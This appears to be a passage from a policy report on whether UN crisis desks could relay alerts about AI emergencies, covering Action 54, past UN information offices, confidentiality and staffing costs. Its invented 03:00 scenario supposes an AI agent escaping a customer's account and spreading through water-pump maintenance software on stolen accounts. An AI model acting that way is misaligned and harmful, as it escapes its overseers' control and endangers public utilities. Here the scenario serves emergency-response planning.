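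The Secretary-General would first assess how severe, widespread and complex the crisis was, and whether existing arrangements could cope. Hoffman (2024), in *Complex Global Shocks, Emergency Platforms, and United Nations Reform*, explains that there would be no numerical threshold. The Secretary-General would consult the presidents of the General Assembly and the Security Council, the countries and regions concerned, and the relevant international organisations. A team of technical experts would then assemble, and the participants would promise money, equipment or changes of policy. This procedure would have settled who calls the meeting, which is the step most likely to go wrong after the UNOCC has passed on an AI alert, but it would not help a duty officer in the first hour.

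Most governments liked the idea, according to Hoffman, but one of the objections was that a crisis would count as "global" only once it hurt rich countries. On 5 September 2024, Hoffman predicted that the coming Summit of the Future would agree on some kind of coordination mechanism. The July draft of the summit's main document, the Pact for the Future, still included "emergency platforms".

Action 54 of the Pact that governments adopted on 22 September, as worded in the text put before the General Assembly, only asks the Secretary-General to "consider approaches" to strengthening the UN's response. Any approach must stay within existing authorities, involve consultation with member states and avoid duplicating the work of other UN bodies. The text upholds the Secretary-General's role in convening governments, but provides for no protocols and no automatic trigger.

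Russia objected even to this, proposing a last-minute amendment to stop the UN from intervening in states' domestic affairs, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 22 September 2024* (2024). Delegates voted not to consider it. According to the official record from the United Nations (2024), Russia's representative had warned that Russia would dissociate itself from the consensus on the Pact if the amendment was not adopted.

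Action 54 defines a complex global shock as an event with severely disruptive consequences for a significant proportion of countries and of the world's population, and effects across several sectors. An AI-driven attack that stopped payments and closed hospitals on three continents would meet this definition. Because the definition requires consequences, it would not cover a warning that might prevent such a disaster, such as a report that someone has stolen a model but may not have used it yet.

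Progress since then has been slow. By June 2025 the Secretariat had set up an internal task team and written a short paper listing the existing mechanisms, according to the United Nations' *Action 54(a)* progress page. Consultations with governments were due in the last quarter of 2025, but no protocols seem to have been agreed as of December 2026. The IISD, a sustainable development institute, reports that officials discussed the Pact at a briefing in February and that governments will review it in 2028. The AI parts of the Pact have moved faster. Guterres counts the new scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance among the Pact's successes, according to the IISD, but neither is meant for emergencies.

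A Secretary-General can still improvise. In April 2022, when food and fuel prices were rising sharply, Guterres convened a crisis response group and recruited six heads of state and government to champion it. The General Assembly welcomed the group a month later. A Secretary-General could probably do the same in an AI crisis, though working out the arrangements during the crisis would delay the response.

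### Two information offices that failed

Governments have long worried that a UN office that collects information will end up spying on them. Dag Hammarskjöld, the second Secretary-General, complained that he knew too little about emerging conflicts, but refused to set up a permanent intelligence service because the UN needed "clean hands". Hammarskjöld's successors tried something more modest, and Willmot traces what happened.

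In 1987 Javier Pérez de Cuéllar created the Office for Research and the Collection of Information. Its staff of about 20 were supposed to gather information from across the UN, study global trends and warn the Secretary-General of trouble. Other departments would not share what they knew, so the office mostly summarised the news. Boutros Boutros-Ghali closed it in 1992.

The next attempt followed the UN's failures in Rwanda and Srebrenica. In 2000 a panel under the Algerian diplomat Lakhdar Brahimi recommended an Information and Strategic Analysis Secretariat, which would combine the UN's scattered analysts and provide early warning. The Security Council said it wanted better analysis, and the General Assembly agreed that the UN needed stronger early warning. Even after Kofi Annan, then Secretary-General, reduced the size of the proposed office, some governments saw it as an intelligence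 agency that might pry into their internal affairs, and member states declined to pay for it.

Willmot cites three reasons that the researchers Micah Zenko and Rebecca Friedman gave for this resistance. Governments dislike having outsiders monitor what happens on their territory. They fear that a prediction of conflict will encourage the people who want to fight. They also worry that investors will leave a country that appears on a watch list. On the first point, the law professor Simon Chesterman writes in *Intelligence Cooperation in International Operations* (2009) that states are understandably wary of "authorising a body to spy on them".

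All three fears apply to AI. A government would not want the UN inspecting its data centres, a public warning could help attackers, and a developer on a UN watch list could quickly lose customers.

Governments were more generous when the purpose was to protect UN staff. After the Baghdad bombing, they funded the security department's threat unit and communications centre, though with fewer posts than Annan had requested. The work was fairly similar to what they had refused to fund in 2000, but its purpose made it much harder to object to.

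### A desk that only listens

Defenders of an AI alert desk can reasonably reply to these fears that the desk would only receive what others chose to send, and would not spy on data centres or collect any other information itself. Chesterman makes the same distinction in *Shared secrets*, arguing that the UN should not try to gather secret intelligence but should be able to receive and use it.

The reply is convincing when a government or developer reports its own problem, but weaker when the call is about somebody else. If an engineer at a Chinese laboratory told the UNOCC that the laboratory had lost control of a model, China would not have chosen to send that information. An American company that accused Chinese hackers of stealing its model would create the same difficulty. The desk would not be spying in either case, but Beijing might see little difference between spying and taking such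 reports.

A desk that only receives reports is also easy to mislead. In 2003 the United States gave the Security Council what it called reliable evidence of weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, but the weapons did not exist. Willmot notes Chesterman's warning that, without a system of its own, the UN depends on its members for intelligence.

Intelligence analysts often show how far they trust a report by grading its source from A to F and its information from 1 to 6, where F and 6 mean that the analyst cannot judge. With these grades, a desk could pass on an engineer's warning without the engineer's name and still tell governments how much to rely on it. If a warning arrived at 03:00, the desk would often have to grade it F6. Governments might find that unhelpful, but they would at least know not to accuse anyone yet.

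The desk must also be willing to pass on news that embarrasses a powerful state. According to Willmot, the Secretariat had information in 1994 about a possible genocide in Rwanda and did not share it with the Security Council, largely because Rwanda was then a member. A duty officer with news of a runaway model in California or Hangzhou would face similar pressure, since the United States and China are permanent members. Written instructions to send each alert to everyone on a fixed list at the same time would make it harder for a nervous superior to leave someone out.

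### Would Washington, Beijing or a developer call?

Governments would probably not report to these units first or give them the details. The United States, Britain and France rely mainly on one another and their own intelligence services for sensitive news, because they expect the Secretariat's version to be later and blander. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. An alert desk would not control anything, but an American official would have to explain that to people who distrust the idea. China would have its own reasons not to tell a UN office in New York about a laboratory's failure. If the United States or China needed to warn the other, it could use the channel for AI incidents that the United States announced in September 2026.

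Governments withhold information even from bodies they support. In the mid-1990s the United States helped create and pay for the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, then withheld intelligence linking senior leaders to atrocities. In 1998 Canada refused to share business information that could have helped clear it in a trade dispute with Brazil over aircraft subsidies.

Carnegie and Carson argue in *Secrets in Global Governance* that states withhold information for fear of exposing their intelligence methods or their companies' secrets, and that they share more when an international organisation can use sensitive information without releasing it widely. AI alerts would often contain both kinds of secret. If the argument holds for AI, better confidentiality would bring the UN more reports without any new legal duty to report.

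The Secretariat starts with little trust from governments. Willmot found that governments have occasionally given it intelligence, but usually removed so much that the rest was of little use. Other governments came to suspect that the states supplying intelligence were influencing the offices that received it, and this suspicion helped get those offices closed.

A developer would have more routine legal concerns. American export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even inside the United States, and the UNOCC's staff come from many countries. The company's lawyers would want to review the message before it was sent, and the attack might be over by the time they finished. OpenAI did contact the UN about the agents that scanned UNCTAD's website, but in that case the UN was the victim.

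An alert can leave out most of what its sender wants to protect. The following is a rough guide to what a sender might share in the first hour:

| Information | Who needs it in the first hour | Main reason for withholding it |
|---|---|---|
| What is at risk, such as hospital software | Every country that may be affected | Fear of public alarm |
| The developer and model involved | Technical contacts, if they must block or disconnect the model | Reputation and share price |
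| Internet addresses that the attacker is using | Technical contacts | They may reveal how someone detected the attack |
| How the attacker got in | Only those who can fix the weakness | Others could copy the attack |
| Model weights or source code | Nobody at the UN | Their theft may be the emergency |

A government could share the first row with the UN and send the rest directly to the countries that need it. The UNOCC's message might then contain little more than a warning and a phone number, but for a country with no other source, that would be much better than no message.

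### Leaks, eavesdroppers and hackers

The UN cannot vet its staff as national agencies do, and it can discipline or dismiss those who leak but not prosecute them. In 2017 Willmot found that the UN applied its rules on classified information poorly and seldom enforced them. She proposed that staff who handle sensitive material should sign an agreement that they could be disciplined for mishandling it, and that interns should not work with these staff. Staff could send the most sensitive papers as numbered copies that recipients sign for, or brief recipients orally. An AI desk could adopt these measures cheaply, although collecting signatures at night would slow it down.

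Vetting would not solve the problem entirely. In the 1970s Arkady Shevchenko, the Soviet diplomat who ran the UN's department for political and Security Council affairs, secretly passed information to the CIA before defecting in 1978. Article 100 of the Charter bars staff from taking instructions from governments and commits governments not to influence them, but anyone sending AI secrets would be unwise to rely on that alone.

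Outsiders also spy on diplomats' communications at the UN. Early in 2003 a translator at Britain's signals intelligence agency leaked an American plan to intercept the calls and emails of Security Council delegations before a vote on Iraq. Chesterman (2006) notes that most diplomats in New York already assumed that such surveillance took place. A government that sent an AI alert through its mission in New York should assume that others are monitoring the mission's communications.

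Hackers also broke into dozens of UN servers in Geneva and Vienna in 2019, and the public learned of it only in January 2020, from the news organisation The New Humanitarian. The attacks by the group that UNICC calls SNIPER came later. A developer would reasonably ask whether the UNOCC's systems are secure before sending it anything about a live attack, though these cases don't show that those systems are insecure today.

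### Immunity and neutrality

Under a 1946 convention, the UN's archives are inviolable and national courts cannot normally hear cases against the UN. This could reassure a developer, because a rival suing the developer could not force the UN to hand over the alert. The rival could still ask a court for the developer's own copy.

The UN's immunity would hurt the developer if the UN leaked an alert, because the developer could not normally sue for its losses. After peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, victims sued the UN in New York, and American courts dismissed the case because the UN was immune. National laws that make companies disclose data breaches are also very hard to enforce against the UN, so an AI desk would need to promise to tell senders promptly if someone stole their information.

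Neutrality depends partly on the Secretary-General. Global Issues' *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres’s agenda ahead of General Assembly* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Guterres named runaway AI as one of three "existential threats". His concern would help an alert desk get attention, but a company might hesitate to report a failure to an office whose head could cite it in a speech. The desk would be more credible if it sent reports only to people on a list that excluded the Secretary-General's speechwriters.

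His successor may have the opposite problem. The campaign group CIVICUS argues in *UN* (2026) that candidates for the job are playing down human rights so that powerful states won't block them. CIVICUS may be judging them harshly because it campaigns on the subject, but candidates do have that incentive. A Secretary-General who needs American and Chinese support for a second term may be slow to report that either country has lost control of a model.

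### The countries outside the smaller groups

A smaller group would find it easier to keep secrets. Ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union, founded the international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. Their specialists could discuss a stolen model more freely than UN diplomats could. But the founders did not include China, and Kenya was the only African country among them.

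The smaller groups cannot match the UN's reach, because no other organisation connects so many governments on every subject. In 2020 the UN's members declared that no other global organisation had its "legitimacy, convening power, and normative impact". UN declarations often contain such praise, but governments do use the UN. Countries that will not join an American or Chinese arrangement still send diplomats to the General Assembly, where rivals can exchange messages without joining each other's arrangements.

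Reach matters most to governments without a large intelligence service. The ten elected members of the Security Council already rely heavily on the Secretariat for information, according to Willmot, and most other UN members have fewer sources. If an AI agent were spreading through hospital software in 60 countries, the United States would probably warn Britain within minutes, but someone would still have to alert countries like Bolivia and Laos.

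## What would it take to add AI alerts to an existing desk?

The UNOCC could start passing on AI alerts within weeks, without new posts. Having AI experts on call at night to advise its duty officers would probably cost about half a million dollars a year. The UN could afford this even now, but it would also need to know whom to call in each country, and it has been cutting the staff who might identify those contacts.

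### Four possible arrangements

| Arrangement | Staff | Procedure | Channels | Authority | Likeliest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The UNOCC relays alerts as it is | No new posts, and a day's training | One page on calling back, relaying word for word and marking messages as unverified | Existing phones, mailboxes and governments' missions in New York | An instruction from the Secretary-General | Nobody who gets the alert can judge it, so it waits until Monday |
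| The UNOCC relays with a script and AI experts on call | One coordinator, and about 12 experts who take turns | The intake script, and rules on when to wake an expert | The same, plus an encrypted mailbox for outsiders | A standing instruction that lets the duty officer send an alert once an expert agrees | The expert confirms the danger, then the officer spends hours looking for the right people abroad |
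| OCHA handles only the physical consequences | No new posts, but engineers who can restore power and water controls join its roster | Other desks ring OCHA's duty officer early | OCHA's existing emergency line and restricted website | What OCHA already has | Nobody rings OCHA until the taps are dry |
| A specialist desk outside these units does the triage and uses the UNOCC to reach the Secretary-General and UN field offices | About 13 people | Full triage, regular drills and a rehearsed handover to the UNOCC | A secure website, national contact points and developers' emergency numbers | An agreement among governments, and another with the UN Secretariat | Important governments stay out |

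The plain relay would work best if the UNOCC accepted alerts only from governments and a few known developers, because they would have done most of the assessment before sending an alert. A warning from an unknown researcher would pass from one political generalist to another without that assessment.

OCHA's part would not be enough on its own, but it is compatible with all the others. These changes cost almost nothing, so the UN should probably make them whatever else it does.

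UNICC, the UN's shared computing centre, could host the specialist desk. It already has cyber analysts on duty day and night, so it could start sooner than a new organisation. It would need permission to serve governments and take calls from people it doesn't know, and the UN agencies it serves would want to be sure that their confidential information stayed separate. The international network of AI safety institutes is another possible host and has more AI expertise, but China was not among its founders. A new organisation could avoid both hosts' problems, but it might take years to open.

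### One invented alert, starting at 03:00

Suppose it is 03:00 on a Sunday in January in New York, and midnight in California. A security engineer at a Californian AI developer calls to report that an agent built on the company's model has escaped from a customer's account. It is spreading through software that engineers use to maintain water pumps remotely in 12 countries, including Kenya and Indonesia. The company has closed the account, but the agent is still running on stolen accounts. The utilities could protect themselves by disconnecting the maintenance software, but someone would have to tell them to do it.

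The company, the attack and every timing below are assumptions. In both columns, we also assume the officer on duty already has permission to send the alert.

| Step | UNOCC with experts on call | Outside specialist desk |
|---|---|---|
| Take the call and ask the questions | 12 minutes, to 03:12 | 10 minutes, to 03:10 |
| Call the company back | 13 minutes, to 03:25, because the public number leads to a recorded message | 2 minutes, to 03:12, on an emergency number that the desk has tested |
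| Find an expert | 15 minutes, to 03:40, because the first one does not answer | None, because an expert took the call |
| Decide whether the report is plausible | 25 minutes, to 04:05 | 18 minutes, to 03:30 |
| Write the alert | 10 minutes, to 04:15 | 5 minutes, to 03:35, including sending it to contact points in all 12 countries. Nine acknowledge it by 03:45 |
| Bring in the UNOCC | None | 10 minutes, to 03:45, including a call back |
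| Ring the Secretary-General's office and email UN offices in the 12 countries | 5 minutes, to 04:20 | 5 minutes, to 03:50 |
| Ring governments' missions in New York, at 10 minutes each | 120 minutes, to 06:20, for all 12 | 30 minutes, to 04:20, for the three countries that have not acknowledged the alert |
| Wait for the last mission to find the right office at home | 60 minutes, to 07:20 | 60 minutes, to 05:20 |

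If the UNOCC sends the alert, it reaches the first government office that can act at about 05:30, an hour after the first diplomat picks up the phone. If the specialist desk sends it, nine countries have it by 03:45, and the last country gets it two hours earlier than it would from the UNOCC.

Very little of that difference comes from knowing about AI. The UNOCC spends 40 minutes finding an expert and getting an answer, and then three hours contacting diplomats. Suppose it had its own list of national cyber agencies, and nine of the 12 answered within ten minutes, as they do for the specialist desk. The first countries would have the alert by 04:25. The officer would then phone the missions of the other three, and the last country would hear at about 05:55, only 35 minutes later than with the specialist desk. On these assumptions, a good contact list would save more time than having specialists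 on the desk. Different assumptions could change that, especially if the report were so strange that the experts needed hours to understand it.

The UNOCC could also save an hour or more with a step not shown in the table: calling the UN's senior representatives in countries such as Kenya and Indonesia before waking those countries' diplomats in New York. At 04:20 in New York it is 12:20 in Nairobi and 16:20 in Jakarta, so the representatives there are awake and may well have a minister's mobile number.

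The specialist desk could easily lose its time advantage when it hands an alert to the UNOCC. A careful duty officer who had never heard of the desk would ask the questions again, and might wake a superior before ringing the Secretary-General's office. A monthly test call would mostly prevent this. If the officer also needed approval to warn 12 governments, finding a superior willing to give it could take another 30 minutes, or the whole night.

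### What a roster costs

Staffing one seat around the clock takes 8,760 hours of work a year. If each person works 1,700 hours a year after holidays, training and sick leave, the seat needs 5.15 people.

UN budget papers give a rough cost for each of them. *Revised estimates relating to the proposed programme budget for 2026* (2025) puts the cost of posts in the Department of Peace Operations at $109.9 million for 2025/26, before the latest cuts. That covers about 472 posts at headquarters, or about $233,000 each. The figure looks reasonable, since the costs in a UN budget paper for the organisation's audit and investigation office work out at about $235,000 per post, including some other costs. OCHA's regular-budget posts cost about $210,000 each.

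An expert on call at home is much cheaper. At $233,000 for 1,700 hours, an hour of work costs $137. Suppose the UN paid a tenth of that, $13.70, for each hour of waiting by the phone, and the full rate for 23 call-outs a year of three hours each. (Twenty-three is the number of messages that reached the expert in the earlier false-alarm example.)

| What the UN would pay for | Calculation | Cost per year |
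|---|---|---|
| One seat filled at all hours | 5.15 × $233,000 | $1.2 million |
| One expert on call at all hours | 8,760 × $13.70 + 69 × $137 | $130,000 |
| The UNOCC with experts on call | One coordinator ($233,000) and two experts on call at a time ($260,000) | $490,000 |
| A specialist desk, staffed day and night | Two seats ($2.4 million) and three people who work by day ($700,000) | $3.1 million |

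Two experts would be on call at a time, because the first might not answer and an all-clear at night would need both. With 12 people on the roster, each would be on call for about nine weeks a year. Some should live in Africa or Asia, where it is daytime when it is night in New York.

The hourly rate for waiting on call is the least certain of these assumptions. If the UN had to pay a quarter of the full rate instead of a tenth, one expert on call would cost about $310,000 a year, and the whole arrangement about $850,000. Engineers who can judge a report about a runaway AI agent can earn far more at an AI developer than the UN pays. Some might join the roster for little or no pay as a public service, but their employers would have to let them interrupt their work when the UN called.

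A specialist desk could save money by leaving its office unstaffed at night, as the IAEA does. Five people working by day and two experts on call would cost about $1.4 million. A caller at 03:00 would then have to wait for somebody to wake up, as callers to the UNOCC do.

### The money the UN has left

The UNOCC's version would cost about one dollar in every 7,000 of the UN's regular budget, which pays for the Secretariat's daily work. According to IISD, the General Assembly set that budget at $3.45 billion for 2026, $270 million less than the year before, and abolished about 2,900 posts. The Secretary-General would find it awkward to ask for even a few new posts so soon after those cuts.

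The final budget largely followed Guterres's proposals of September 2025, which show where the cuts fell. OCHA was to lose 10 of its 71 regular-budget posts and four temporary positions. Those posts are a small part of OCHA, which relies mostly on voluntary donations. Its managers planned to protect essential coordination and update field guides and maps less often, so the emergency line is probably safe. UNDSS, the security department, was to lose 202 posts, and UNCTAD, whose website the AI agents scanned, 77.

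It is harder to tell what happened to the UNOCC. Many headquarters staff who work on peacekeeping are paid from a separate budget, the peacekeeping support account. The Department of Peace Operations was to lose 67 posts and temporary positions from that account. The United Nations' *Proposed programme budget for 2026* (2025), published that April, listed 56 support account posts for the office in which the UNOCC sits day to day. By September the planned number was 49. The seven lost posts were mostly junior, but it is unclear whether any belonged to the watch room.

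A change to the UNOCC's leadership may matter more. Guterres proposed that from April 2026 voluntary donations should pay for the Under-Secretary-General for Policy, one of the UNOCC's two bosses, and the post's team. The arrangement would end with his own term on 31 December, and the United Nations document lists the post among several "time-bound functions". If his successor does not renew it, someone will have to decide in January who receives the UNOCC's news about anything other than peacekeeping. A new Secretary-General who is already changing that reporting line could assign responsibility for AI alerts at the same time, without spending anything.

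Money for the support account is likely to stay tight. Each peacekeeping mission pays a share of the account, as casquebleu explains in *The contingency plan for peacekeeping financing, explained*, and the missions are shrinking. In May UN officials asked for $5.2 billion for peacekeeping in 2026/27, a cut of 7.5 per cent, according to UN Transcripts' *Fifth Committee, 30th plenary meeting* (2026). *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, reports that the General Assembly approved $5.1 billion in July, 10 per cent less than the year before. Cuts to posts on the support account applied to only half of 2025/26, so their full effect comes in the present budget year.

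Guterres has proposed a regular budget of $3.3 billion for 2027, which is $40.8 million, or 1.2 per cent, below the 2026 level, according to Global Issues' *‘Need for UN has never been greater,’ UN chief says* (2026). (That 2026 level must be lower than $3.45 billion, presumably because it leaves out one-off costs.) The cut is much smaller than the last one, but Guterres plans to abolish or downgrade more posts and move others out of expensive cities. The United States wants to go much further. In IANS's *US seeks $1 billion UN budget cut, 4,000 posts* (2026), a State Department spokesman described a drive to cut more than $1 billion and said that 4,000 posts could go. He also wanted the UN to do less and concentrate on peace. He might like an AI alert desk as a way to prevent conflict, or object to it as an extra task for the UN.

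Even if the budget is approved, the money may not arrive. In July the UN's controller, Chandramouli Ramanathan, warned that cash for the regular budget would run out by the end of August unless member states paid more of what they owed. He expected the United States to end the year about $1.8 billion in arrears if it made no new payments, according to Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026). When cash is short, managers leave posts empty. A watch room can't do that for long, because three people can't cover a seat that needs five.

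Alternatively, a few governments could easily pay the $490,000 a year through voluntary contributions, and they could start before the next budget. But they could also stop at any time, and a duty officer would face a conflict of interest if an alert concerned a laboratory in a donor's country. Money from AI developers would create a worse conflict, because an alert could concern the donor itself.

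### Is the UN merging its crisis desks?

A merger of crisis desks would be a good time to add AI to a desk's duties. It would also be easy to justify as a way to save money, since the UNOCC, UNDSS and UNICEF all run watch rooms and at least two of these are in New York. The UN's current reform programme, UN80, covers mergers of several agencies and departments, but the crisis desks do not seem to be included. The United Nations' *UN80 Initiative Action Plan* (2025) divides the reforms into 31 packages with 87 actions, and no package title mentions crisis centres or watch rooms. Officials may still quietly merge some of the desks to save money.

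Some of the reforms could help an alert desk anyway. One package, led by the head of the International Telecommunication Union (the UN's telecommunications agency), would create a system for finding experts across the UN and lending them to governments and UN country teams. The system is meant for development advice during office hours, but it could also supply names for an on-call roster. Another package reviews the committees in which the UN's senior managers meet. That review could settle who calls a meeting about an AI alert, if someone raises the question.

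The political and peacekeeping departments also plan to pool their experts in data and AI to improve early warning, according to the United Nations' *Shifting Paradigms* (2025). Those experts would mostly use AI to study conflicts, which takes different skills from working out why an AI agent will not shut down. But they would sit close to the UNOCC, so on weekdays a duty officer could ask them about a confusing message.

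The UN80 packages were due to finish by December 2026, so a proposal to combine the desks, or to assign AI alerts to one of them, would now have to wait for the next Secretary-General.

### What a UN desk would add to the initiatives of 2026

Governments and companies took three other steps relevant to AI alerts in the autumn of 2026, but none of them gives every country someone to call.

On 23 November Guterres called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. He will be out of office for most of that year. If governments do negotiate a framework, it could supply what the UNOCC cannot create for itself, such as a duty to report and a contact point in every country. In turn, a UNOCC that had relayed alerts for some months, even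 practice ones, could tell the negotiators which governments answered the phone and which questions callers could not answer. Negotiators tend to argue about definitions, and a few real calls would give them concrete cases to discuss. Governments should not delay the relay until the framework is agreed, because negotiations may well take longer than a year.

Six countries and ten companies promised to share alerts about serious incidents when they signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, along with France and Canada. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. The signatories set no deadlines, so a company could keep its promise and still report an incident weeks after it happened. A UN desk could not impose a deadline,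 but it could pass a signatory's alert to the governments that did not sign, which is nearly all of them. The desk would also give the three developers a practical reason to hand over their emergency numbers, since they have already promised to share such alerts.

In September, Washington announced a US-China channel for AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*), which will probably be the fastest route for the most dangerous cases. If an American developer lost control of an agent that was attacking Chinese hospitals, officials in Washington should use that channel rather than go through a UN duty officer in New York. But the UN has 191 other members, and neither country has an obvious duty to tell them what passes through the channel. A UN desk could offer to send them a short version approved by both governments, with the name of the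 software at risk and what to disconnect. The two governments might take hours to agree on even two sentences, so they should settle the wording in advance and leave blanks for the details.
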